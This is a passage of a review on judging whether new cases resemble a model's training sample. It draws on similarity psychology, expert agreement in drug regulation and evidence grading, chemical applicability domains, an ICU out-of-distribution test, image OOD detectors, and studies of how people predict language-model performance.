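Goodman objected that two things are similar only in some stated respect. This worried psychologists because it seemed to leave their theories of similarity with nothing to explain. Medin and colleagues replied that comparing two things determines many of the respects in which people judge their similarity. For example, few people mention that cinemas sell chocolate bars when listing the properties of chocolate bars, but this was the most common answer when Medin and colleagues asked what chocolate bars have in common with popcorn.

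In their first experiment, 24 students listed the similarities and differences between pairs of drawings. Some drawings were ambiguous. One shape could have three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump at the side counted. Students tended to say it had three prongs when they compared it with a clearly three-pronged shape, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Across the ambiguous drawings, an average of about 16 descriptions agreed with the comparison drawing and about 5 did not. When the features were clear, about 6 descriptions matched the comparison drawing and 19 differed from it.

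A training sample that a clinician knows only from a vague description is like the ambiguous shape. If the clinician fills gaps in the description with features of the patient at hand, almost any patient will seem to fit. A precise description would give the clinician definite features to contrast with the patient's. This is a conjecture from an experiment with drawings. The contrast model predicts the opposite, that a patient known in detail will look exceptional. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the clinician treats a feature the description doesn't mention as absent from the sample or as unknown.

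Another experiment by Medin and colleagues showed that a similarity rating can depend on what else people rate at the same time. When students rated each pair separately, they gave sunrise and sunset 4.6 out of 9 and sunrise and sunbeam 5.2. When they saw all three words together, the order reversed, with scores of 6.4 and 5.7. The researchers think people who see only a pair of opposites notice the one way the words differ, while a third word draws attention to what the opposites share. The order reversed completely in only 4 of 38 sets of words.

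Context can also help by indicating which similarities matter. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou that Medin and colleagues describe, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when given the context of pets than when given no context. A clinician might likewise attend to different features if asked whether a patient is like the training patients "in ways that affect the risk of deterioration" rather than simply whether the patient is similar. The clinician would still have to know which features affect the risk.

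### Surface and structural likeness

Psychologists distinguish between surface similarity, where two cases look alike, and structural similarity, where they work alike because their parts are related in similar ways. Two cases can have either kind of similarity without the other.

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of students thought of it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sent small groups along many roads at once. About 30% of these students solved the tumour problem without prompting, and about 75% did once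 the experimenters told them to use the story. So most of them could apply the analogy, but many did not notice that it was relevant.

Expertise helps people notice structure. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked physics students and physicists to sort textbook problems into groups. Novices grouped problems by the objects in them, such as inclined planes or springs, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. Medin and colleagues describe this difference as quite general.

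These findings suggest that people will compare a case with the training sample on visible features and overlook how those features lead to the outcome. A judge may be wary of a score for a female defendant because the training sample was mostly male, but accept one for a man from a county with different bail practices. In Liu and colleagues' bail data, leaving one gender out of the training sample barely affected accuracy. A difference in bail practices, however, could change how a defendant's record relates to their chance of missing court.

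Expertise in the subject only partly helps people judge whether a new case resembles a model's training cases. Physicists can sort physics problems by their underlying principle because that principle determines the answer. A prediction model's error depends partly on how the outcome arises, which an experienced cardiologist may know a great deal about, but also on what the model learned, which the cardiologist may know nothing about.

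People get better at seeing structure when they are asked to compare examples. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak had students read two stories with the same underlying solution and describe how they were alike. These students solved the tumour problem without a hint about twice as often as students who had compared one such story with an unrelated one. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999), Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner had management students learn a bargaining strategy from two written cases. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as those who studied them separately.

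In both experiments, the researchers picked examples that shared a structure, and the students only had to identify it. A clinician deciding whether a model applies would need examples chosen by someone who already knows which differences make the model fail.

### Extrapolation beyond familiar values

A case can be unlike the training sample because one value lies outside the sample's range, as with the 19-year-old defendant. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) studied how people handle such cases when they have learned the pattern themselves. Participants learned to predict the length of one bar from the length of another. The relation between the two lengths was linear, exponential or quadratic. After training, participants made predictions from lengths outside the range they had practised.

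Participants' predictions went well beyond the trained answers and followed the general shape of the curve, so they were not simply repeating the answer for the nearest length they knew. But the predictions had systematic errors, and individuals differed noticeably, most of all on the quadratic. Practising on more distinct lengths within the same range did not change the extrapolations. In the model that best fitted the results, people remember individual examples, recall the ones closest to the new length, and extend a straight line through them.

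If judges extrapolate this way, a judge who has seen the risk of missing court fall steadily with age among defendants over 25 will expect it to be higher still at 19. A risk model that fits a straight line predicts the same. The judge may then find the score plausible and take the agreement as a sign that the model applies, although neither the judge's impression nor the model's formula is based on evidence from teenagers. The individual differences suggest that another judge with the same experience might disagree.

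### From a model's observed answers to new questions

Users of a large language model usually know nothing about its training sample but have seen some of its answers. They must judge whether a new question is enough like those it has answered well.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about how a language model would perform. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tests in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change.

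A small language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the survey predicted which pairs of questions changed people's minds with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that considered only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same test scored 0.69, so people relied on more than the subject label. They were also more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted probabilities of 46% and 32%.

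People made wrong predictions about a model when its strengths differed from human ones. A person needs simple arithmetic to solve an economics problem about income and savings, and participants who saw a model solve one became more confident that it could do such arithmetic. But Llama-2, a model from 2023, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Suppose model 1 can do only arithmetic, while model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is usually easier. A user who understands model 1 will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. If the same user assumes that model 2 can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

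They then tested whether this happened with eight real models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched people's expectations best when the researchers counted both kinds of mistake equally. It came last when they set the penalty for trusting a wrong answer high enough to suit a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it was right. This second result is less secure because the estimates of people's beliefs came from the small model trained on the survey, no one in the study chose which questions to give to which system, and GPT-4's score of 0.379 was close to the best model's 0.392. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The evidence on how people generalise may have lasted better, although Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they gained experience with the models.

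One reason for such mistakes may be that people use human beings as the remembered example. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI system's choices, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. In a supplementary experiment, 300 participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately.

People also expect one system to be about equally good at everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) measured how this expectation affects decisions. Its 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, using figures for sunshine,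 temperature and wind. One crop was easy because participants received a useful rule for it, and the other was hard. Participants saw the AI's record on both crops in 20 past rounds and 10 practice rounds, and could then hand over either prediction to it.

In four of the six groups, the AI always made the best possible prediction for the easy crop. Participants handed that crop over to it 46% of the time when it was also good at the hard crop, but only 35% of the time when it made large errors there. In a second version, with a different pattern of errors, the share fell from 52% to 41%. Participants had seen the AI's good record on the easy crop, and they could learn nothing about its performance on one crop from its errors on the other. In the other two groups, the AI made its errors on the easy crop, which could make people more willing to hand over the hard one. Erlei and colleagues therefore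 found that people failed to judge the two tasks separately, but not simply that trust spreads from one task to another.

A later experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), tracked people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy as they moved between tasks. The 240 participants used what appeared to be one system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, but the researchers had scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed between tasks. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Carrying over part of an estimate is sensible if a system's accuracy on one task is a guide to its accuracy on another, though carrying over too much is still a mistake. Biswas and colleagues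 treat a complete reset as the rational response, which is too strict for systems in general use.

Participants were also slow to correct their estimates within a task. They revised them in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the correct revision was from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have stopped at about 70%. These participants knew when a new task began, and the AI's answers soon gave them evidence about it. A clinician has no such signal when a patient unlike the training cases follows a long run of typical ones, and may see too few such patients to correct a mistaken estimate.

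## How far specialists agree when they judge resemblance

Most similarity experiments use students, who have nothing at stake and often no special knowledge of what they are comparing. Drug regulators and medical reviewers judge resemblance as part of their jobs. Researchers have measured how often these specialists agree with one another and, in a few cases, with their own earlier answers.

### Similar molecules in European drug law

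A European law on orphan drugs, which are medicines for rare diseases, requires regulators to decide whether two molecules are similar. A disease that affects no more than 5 in 10,000 people may have too few patients for a company to recover the cost of developing a treatment, so the law gives the first company ten years of market exclusivity. During that time, regulators may not authorise a similar medicine for the same disease. A rival company has to convince the European Medicines Agency that its drug is not similar to the protected one.

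*The use of 2D fingerprint methods* (Franco, Porta and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules at the time. The original regulation did not define "similar". A second regulation defined a similar substance as one that has the same principal structural features, though not necessarily all the same features, and acts by the same mechanism. It left open which features are principal. A committee of experts from the member states settled each case by vote, relying largely on their own judgement. The first company lost protection that the law had promised it if they wrongly called a new drug different, and patients could wait years for another treatment if they wrongly called it similar.

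Franco and colleagues studied how far specialists in assessing medicines agree on whether molecules are structurally similar. They sent the specialists drawings of 100 pairs of drug-like molecules, chosen to cover the whole range from very different to almost identical. The 143 who replied, 128 of them from the European Union, answered yes or no to whether the two molecules in each pair were similar.

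Fewer than one in ten experts saw a similarity in 38 of the pairs, and at least nine in ten saw one in another 21. The experts were more divided on the other 41. On nine of those, between 40% and 60% answered yes, so two experts picked at random would have agreed only about half the time. A company whose drug was in one of these nine pairs could have won or lost its case depending on who sat on the committee.

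The way the molecules were drawn may have caused some of the disagreement. In some pairs the common parts were lined up, while in others one molecule was turned so that the common parts were harder to spot. Franco and colleagues left the drawings unchanged because committee members face the same difficulty.

They then tested whether a computed score could predict the majority's answer. A molecular fingerprint is a list of structural features, such as particular rings or chains of atoms, that records which ones a molecule has. The researchers compared two fingerprints with the Tanimoto coefficient:

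T = c / (a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of features in the two molecules and c is the number they share. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, then T = 30/60 = 0.5. Unlike Tversky's contrast model, the Tanimoto coefficient counts every feature equally, however salient it is.

The computed scores followed the experts' opinions closely. For one common fingerprint, ECFP4, the fitted relation was

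ln(p / (1 − p)) = −12.754 + 25.24T,

where p is the probability that most experts call the pair similar. This probability rises from 7% at T = 0.4 to 92% at T = 0.6. With the best cut-off for each, the six fingerprints that the researchers tried matched the majority on between 91 and 96 of the 100 pairs.

Franco and colleagues had chosen those cut-offs using the same 100 pairs, so they also tested the fingerprints on 100 pairs from real applications. Four of the six fingerprints matched the committee's decision on 96 to 98 pairs, one on 92 and one on 71. But the committee had judged 89 of the pairs not similar, so a rule that always answered "not similar" would have been right 89 times. The four best fingerprints still did much better, making two to four mistakes instead of eleven. The 100 pairs also involved only 51 molecules, so they provide less evidence than 100 unrelated pairs would.

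### Pairs chosen to be difficult

The experts in Franco and colleagues' study saw only flat drawings, although a drug's three-dimensional shape affects how it binds to its target. In *Molecular Similarity Perception Based on Machine-Learning Models*, Gandini, Marcou and colleagues (2022) chose 100 new pairs of molecules, including many that were similar in flat structure but not in three-dimensional shape, or the reverse. They recruited 418 people through chemistry departments, most of them professors or researchers. Each person judged five pairs and could view the molecules both as flat drawings and as models they could rotate.

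On average, 82% of answers were "similar" when computed measures of flat and three-dimensional similarity were both high, and 92% were "dissimilar" when both were low. When the measures conflicted, the answers divided almost evenly. The larger share averaged 56% for pairs alike only in the flat drawing and 51% for pairs alike only in three dimensions. Each figure is an average over 25 pairs, so individual pairs may not have divided people evenly.

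Gandini and colleagues also fitted models to predict the majority's answer. A model that used only flat similarity was right on 81 of the 100 new pairs, and all 19 mistakes were on pairs where the measures conflicted. The same model was right on 92 of Franco and colleagues' pairs, few of which had such a conflict. Adding three-dimensional similarity raised these scores only to 84 and 95. Gandini and colleagues suggest that people rely on the flat drawing when in doubt.

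The choice of pairs in the earlier study therefore partly explains both the fingerprints' success and the experts' agreement. Similarly, people judging whether a sample of defendants aged 25 or over covers a particular person would probably agree about a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old, but that would give little idea of how far they would agree about a 24-year-old with an unusual record.

### Whether chemists repeat their own judgements

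A specialist who disagrees with colleagues may hold a consistent but different view, or may judge the same case differently from one day to the next. Researchers can tell which only by showing the specialist the same case twice.

*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) reports an experiment run during a real review at the drug company Pharmacia. Thirteen chemists were reviewing about 22,000 compounds that the company might acquire and rejecting any they considered undesirable. The researchers divided the compounds into 11 lists and secretly added the same 250 compounds to each, all of which a senior chemist had already rejected. Most of the chemists reviewed two lists, so they saw the added compounds twice. The chemists were not very consistent in what they rejected. Franco and colleagues, summarising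 the experiment, note that even the same chemist might give different assessments on different occasions.

Later studies express consistency as a number, usually kappa. The simple percentage of cases on which two judges agree can mislead, because they would agree on some cases even if their answers were unrelated. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

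Suppose two clinicians look at the same 100 patients, and each marks 10 as unlike the training sample. Both mark the same five patients and neither marks 85 of the others, so they agree about 90 of the 100. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Suppose two other clinicians mark five patients each, with no overlap. They also agree about 90 patients, but chance agreement is now 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. They agree only about patients whom neither marked, so their 90% agreement doesn't help a hospital identify unusual patients.

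*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) reports kappa for two trial rounds of a study at Novartis, another drug company. Chemists chose the molecule they preferred from each pair. Kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. When the same chemist saw a pair again, kappa between the two choices averaged about 0.60 in both rounds. Careless slips alone would lower both kinds of agreement about equally, so the gap suggests that the chemists also had lasting differences of opinion, although some may have agreed with themselves because they remembered their earlier choices.

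Specialists can also differ in how strict they are. In an earlier Novartis study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, chemists decided which small molecules belonged in a drug-screening collection. Chemistry World reported that individual chemists approved from 7% to 97% of the molecules, and that three-quarters of them agreed on only 8% of the set. Two chemists who rank the molecules in the same order could still disagree about most of them if one approves far more than the other. Clinicians could likewise agree about which patients are the most unusual but not about how unusual a patient must be before they distrust the model. But strictness can't explain the disagreement that Choung and colleagues found, because their chemists had to choose one molecule from each pair.

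The specialists in all three studies judged which molecules were desirable, not which were alike, so the results are only indirect evidence about judgements of resemblance. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* also describes earlier, more relevant research in which experts sorted living things into groups. Tree experts who specialised in landscaping, maintenance or taxonomy mostly agreed, but only the landscapers tended to group trees by their usefulness. In northern Wisconsin, Native American fishermen relied more on ecology when they grouped local fish, while fishermen from the majority culture relied more on the animals' form. As one would expect from Goodman's argument, people with different purposes can compare things in different respects without either group being wrong.

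### Whether a study applies to a given population

Medical reviewers make a judgement closer to the clinician's when they decide whether research on one group of patients applies to another. Many who review studies of prediction models use PROBAST, a checklist that covers risk of bias (flaws that could distort a study's results) and applicability. To assess applicability, they rate their concern that a study's participants, predictors or outcome differ from those they are interested in. In *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) rated ten studies that developed models used to predict recovery from traumatic brain injury. They had high concern about the applicability of three, whose models were for intensive-care patients in general.

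Most published agreement figures for PROBAST are about risk of bias. Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, gathered ratings from 139 reviews and found kappas of only 0.04 to 0.26 for the checklist's main sections. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (2023) also found low agreement among reviewers without targeted guidance, and recommends intensive training and specific decision rules. The two reviewers in *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2026) reached a higher kappa of 0.78 on 19 studies, but that figure combines risk of bias with applicability, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on applicability alone.

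More direct evidence comes from GRADE, a widely used system for rating the quality of evidence about treatments. Reviewers lower the rating for "indirectness" if, for example, the patients in the trials differ from those the treatment is meant for. According to *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023), this criterion requires the most judgement.

Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, broke the GRADE system down into specific questions. Two reviewers, from a group of seven with 2 to 10 years' experience, independently answered the questions for each of 29 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of several trials. They agreed well on most questions. Kappa was 0.89 for whether the trials had assigned patients to treatments in a properly random order. But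 the reviewers agreed less often than chance would predict on whether the patients in the trials were applicable to the target population, and on whether the treatments were applicable.

The reviewers could have agreed about most of the meta-analyses and still had a kappa below zero if they nearly always answered that the patients were applicable. This happened with the two clinicians who agreed about 90 patients but had a kappa of −0.05. Meader and colleagues report no percentages that would settle whether it happened here. Either way, when one reviewer thought that the patients were not applicable, the other was no more likely than usual to think so too, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to catch the exceptions.

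Meader and colleagues suggest that the target population may not have been clear enough. The reviewers also worked alone, whereas a review team would normally discuss how to apply the criteria and could consult specialists in the disease. Discussion and specialist advice might improve agreement, but this experiment did not test either.

An overall rating can hide this kind of disagreement. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, fed the answers to the same checklist into a program that calculated a rating for each GRADE criterion. Kappa for overall indirectness was 0.69, although agreement on patients and treatments was very low. The program gave the most weight to an easier question, whether the trials had measured the outcome of interest or only a surrogate, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

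Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, left the applicability of the patients out of their ratings because published guidance conflicted on whether to include it. Their pairs of reviewers agreed on directness every time in two systematic reviews and 41% of the time in a third. They could not calculate kappa for the third because one reviewer had rated everything as direct. Among these GRADE studies, only the checklist experiment measured agreement on whether the patients were applicable, and it found no agreement beyond chance.

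### Agreement without accuracy

Specialists can agree completely that two things are alike and still be wrong to expect them to behave alike. Chemists often rely on the principle that similar molecules have similar properties, which Gandini and colleagues describe as the basis of the whole subject. But the principle has exceptions called activity cliffs, in which a small change to a molecule greatly changes its effect on the same target.

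Oxymorphone is a strong opioid painkiller, while naloxone is a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The two molecules have the same ring framework and differ only in a small group attached to a nitrogen atom. Both bind to the same receptors in the brain, but oxymorphone activates them and naloxone blocks them. Experts looking at drawings of the molecules would very probably call them similar, perhaps unanimously, but anyone who used oxymorphone to predict naloxone's effect would be badly wrong. A model can therefore make a bad prediction for a molecule well inside the model's applicability domain, the stated range of cases for which its predictions are considered supported.

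The European definition of similarity guards against this mistake by requiring the same mechanism as well as a similar structure. A clinician comparing a patient's recorded features with a description of the training sample has no second test like this unless they also know how those features lead to the outcome.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Gandini and colleagues included molecules that look different on paper because some of them might still interact with a protein in the same way. A panel that relied on the drawings could agree that two such molecules were unlike even though they have the same effect.

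Asking more experts, or averaging their answers, would not correct a mistake they all share. Matching their opinion does not make a computed score more valid either, because the fingerprints and Franco and colleagues' experts both used the flat structure. To test validity, researchers would have to compare the judgements with what the molecules do. Gandini and colleagues' pairs would allow this, because they chose only molecules with an already measured strength against a target protein. However, they used the experts' answers to model opinion and did not check whether the pairs people called similar were also close in strength.

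## How well automatic measures of resemblance work

A fixed formula for scoring resemblance always gives the same case the same score, unlike the chemists and medical reviewers who judge by eye. Consistent scores aren't necessarily valid, so researchers test them against a model's actual errors, as chemists have done for more than twenty years.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Regulators often have to assess chemicals that nobody has tested. They can use models that predict a chemical's effects, such as toxicity to fish, from its structure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2004) published five principles for validating such models. The third is that a model should have a defined applicability domain, because these models simplify chemistry and can be reliable only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

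The OECD's 2007 guidance illustrates the idea with a model that fits a straight line to the molecular weights and narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than anything in the sample and octanol is heavier, so both are outside. The caution is reasonable. In one series of aldehydes, for example, the relation between toxicity and a measure of fat solubility no longer holds for molecules with more than ten carbon atoms, because they act by a different mechanism.

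Developers have more ways to measure resemblance when a model uses many features. They can use the range of each feature, the smallest convex region that contains the training cases, the distance from the training cases' average, or an estimate of how densely training cases fill each region. The first two can include large areas with no training cases. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training cases arranged in a circle, where the convex region includes the empty middle.

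A common rule uses leverage, which measures distance from the sample's average. In a straight-line model with one feature and n training chemicals, a chemical z standard deviations from the average has leverage

h = (1 + z²) / n.

The usual warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of features plus one and the 3 is a convention. With one feature, the level is 6/n, so a chemical exceeds it when z is greater than √5, or about 2.2. The OECD guidance applies the rule to a model of toxicity to minnows fitted to 86 chemicals, which gives a warning level of 6/86, or 0.07. Two of the eight test chemicals and six of the training chemicals exceeded it. The calculation doesn't use the model's errors.

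Other cut-offs are just as loosely related to error. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) measured the Tanimoto similarity between each candidate molecule and its nearest neighbour in the training sample. Among the training molecules themselves, 95% had a nearest-neighbour similarity above 0.2465, which gave one possible cut-off. The researchers instead selected candidates using 0.35, a round number between that figure and 0.40. Whether a candidate counted as similar enough depended so strongly on the cut-off that they reported the results for all three values. A developer also has to choose the similarity measure, and the software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) includes 11. Two developers could therefore each apply their chosen method consistently and still give opposite answers about the same molecule and training sample.

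Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), regulators should check whether a substance is inside the model's domain and then, separately, whether the prediction is reliable, for example by looking at how well the model did on similar substances. They should normally discard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain. For a substance near the boundary, they should use the second check to decide whether to accept the prediction.

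### How error grows with distance

In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) looked for measures that would predict a model's accuracy on 20 sets of molecules. The two useful measures were similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules nearby.

Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, built a model that predicts 11 kinds of toxicity and related biological activity, and sorted its test molecules into four equal groups by similarity to the nearest training molecule. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic molecule higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The average AUROC was 0.77 in the least similar group and 0.86 in the most similar. The gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates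 also shrank, from 0.13 to 0.08.

So on average the model was worse on unfamiliar molecules but still much better than guessing. Tasks differed widely, however. For activity at one part of the oestrogen receptor, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 across the four groups, while for a standard test of whether a chemical causes mutations it changed only modestly. A cut-off that suits the first task would reject good predictions on the second. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) points out that even within one task, error increases with distance from the sample only on average, and some molecules close to the sample have larger errors than some far from it.

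The model's own confidence is an alternative to distance that takes little extra computation. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared how well the two rank predictions by reliability, using ten chemical data sets and six types of model. Averaged over the data sets, every confidence measure beat every distance measure for all six types. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the model's estimated probability ranked predictions significantly better than chance on all ten data sets, while the best distance measure did so on five.

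Their explanation is that distance measures ignore the outcomes in the training sample. Like the defendant with thirty missed court dates, an isolated molecule can be far from the boundary between "toxic" and "harmless" and therefore easy to classify. Errors are more likely near the boundary, where the two classes overlap, even for familiar molecules.

Klingspohn and colleagues took their test molecules from the same population as the training sample, mostly by splitting each data set at random, so this is good evidence about such molecules. It is weaker evidence about molecules from elsewhere, because a model's confidence may itself be wrong for them, as when a classifier of cats and dogs confidently labels an aeroplane a cat. Schultz and colleagues tested models of materials on groups increasingly unlike the training sample. Cases in regions with few training examples generally had larger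 errors, and the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also less accurate there. Distance seems most useful when new cases come from a different population than the training sample, and confidence when they come from the same one.

No definition of "in the domain" is uniquely right, so Schultz and colleagues also had to decide what would count as a correct answer. They tried four definitions, based on chemical similarity, the error on a single case, the error on a group of cases, and the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates.

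Conformal prediction returns every answer that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, instead of drawing a boundary around the training cases. A user may therefore see "toxic", "harmless" or both. *Beyond Heuristics* reports that, for a collection of toxicity models, the returned set contained the right answer at least as often as the 90% target. However, a set with both answers counts as correct whichever one is right. Strømme and colleagues set a target of 95%, and their software returned both answers for 80% of molecules when predicting acute oral toxicity. The method's guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the cases used to calibrate it, so it doesn't hold for the cases that a resemblance judgement is supposed to catch.

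### A test in intensive care

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) tested an out-of-distribution score on a type of model that three Dutch hospitals already use to estimate the risk that a patient leaving intensive care will die or return there within seven days. Using records of 44,837 patients, they fitted one model to each hospital's patients and a fourth to the pooled patients of two large teaching hospitals. They then tried all four on patients at the third, an academic hospital in Amsterdam.

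The score came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a patient's record into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. It rebuilds records like those it was trained on more accurately, so a large error suggests an unusual case.

The academic hospital's own model did best overall, with an AUROC of 0.765 against 0.711 for the pooled model. But its performance fell as the scores rose, while the pooled model and the two teaching hospitals' separate models stayed fairly stable at a lower level. Above the 99th percentile of scores, all the models got worse by similar amounts.

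The autoencoder had learned from the pooled patients, so its score measured how much a patient differed from the pooled model's training sample. Yet that model's performance hardly changed as the score rose, except at the extreme. The model that steadily worsened had been trained on a different sample. For about 99% of patients, then, the score was little help in predicting where the pooled model would do badly.

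Cardiac surgery probably explains much of the pattern. The academic hospital's model was much better at ranking the hospital's cardiac patients than its other patients (AUROC 0.773 versus 0.681), and when the researchers left cardiac patients out, all the models performed about equally well. If low-scoring groups contained more cardiac patients, that alone would make the academic hospital's model look worse as scores rose.

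The drop above the 99th percentile is more encouraging, but it rests on few patients. One percent of the academic hospital's 15,328 patients is about 150 people, and at the hospital's average rate about nine of them would have died or returned. Record-keeping can also affect the score, because autoencoders are sensitive to how often measurements are recorded. This frequency differed between the hospitals, probably because of local habits rather than how ill the patients were. Dam and colleagues suggest that a high score could prompt clinicians to treat a prediction with caution. Their results support this for patients with the most extreme scores, but hardly at all for the rest.

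### How an image detector works

Researchers who build image detectors usually ask a narrower question, which is whether a picture belongs to any category the classifier knows. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called InterNeg. It uses CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image-text pairs to turn each image and each text into a list of numbers. The more similar the two lists, the better the text fits the image.

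The detector first compares a new picture with the names of all the known categories, such as "triceratops" or "goose". It then compares the picture with thousands of "negative" words from a large dictionary, none of which names a known category. It converts each similarity into a positive number that grows steeply as the match improves, and calculates

S = K / (K + N),

where K is the total for the category names and N the total for the negative words. If K is 6 and N is 2, then S is 0.75. If S falls below a chosen threshold, the detector rejects the picture as foreign.

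The result depends on the choice of negative words. An earlier detector picked words that were unlike the category names, but such words can still fit a picture. Xu and colleagues show a picture of a triceratops that matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". InterNeg therefore compares words with pictures. It averages the training pictures in each category and keeps a word only if it is further from every category's average than that category's own name is. During use, it also adds pictures that it classifies as foreign with high confidence as extra negative entries. This usually helps, but a picture's score can then depend on which pictures came before it.

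### Cases far outside the sample and just outside it

Benchmarks for these detectors separate far cases from near ones. For a classifier of everyday objects, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives handwritten digits and surface textures as examples of far cases, while near cases are similar objects from categories the classifier never learned.

Current detectors do well on far cases. SUPREME, an earlier detector, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on pictures of textures when used with a classifier for the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. InterNeg improved on earlier detectors by less than one percentage point on the standard four-part benchmark that includes those textures. Its gain was 5.5 points on a benchmark of near cases, which Xu and colleagues describe as more challenging.

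Near cases are harder partly because of how they were chosen. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's categories are so varied that the benchmark's makers sorted the foreign collections into near and far by how hard they were to detect. Detectors were therefore bound to do worse on the near ones. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, the makers sorted by content instead, and near cases can still be much harder. *BootOOD* (2025) lists an older detector based on Mahalanobis distance that scored 0.66 on far cases and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on near ones. This is only one weak detector, but it shows how badly a reasonable distance formula can fail on cases just outside the sample.

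The best method also depends on how far the new case is from the training data. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet pictures tended to do better on near cases, while a lighter detector that used 50,000 pictures beat them all on far cases. A hospital that chose a detector by its results on far cases could get one that works poorly for patients who differ only slightly from the training sample.

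A measure with a high AUROC can still miss many foreign pictures. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, SUPREME had an average AUROC of 0.955 on the four-part benchmark, but it accepted 20% of the foreign pictures when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

Li and colleagues found that even with larger models and more training data, detectors still treat a classifier's uncertainty, or a picture's distance from the training pictures, as a sign that the picture is out-of-distribution. They doubt that better engineering can solve this.

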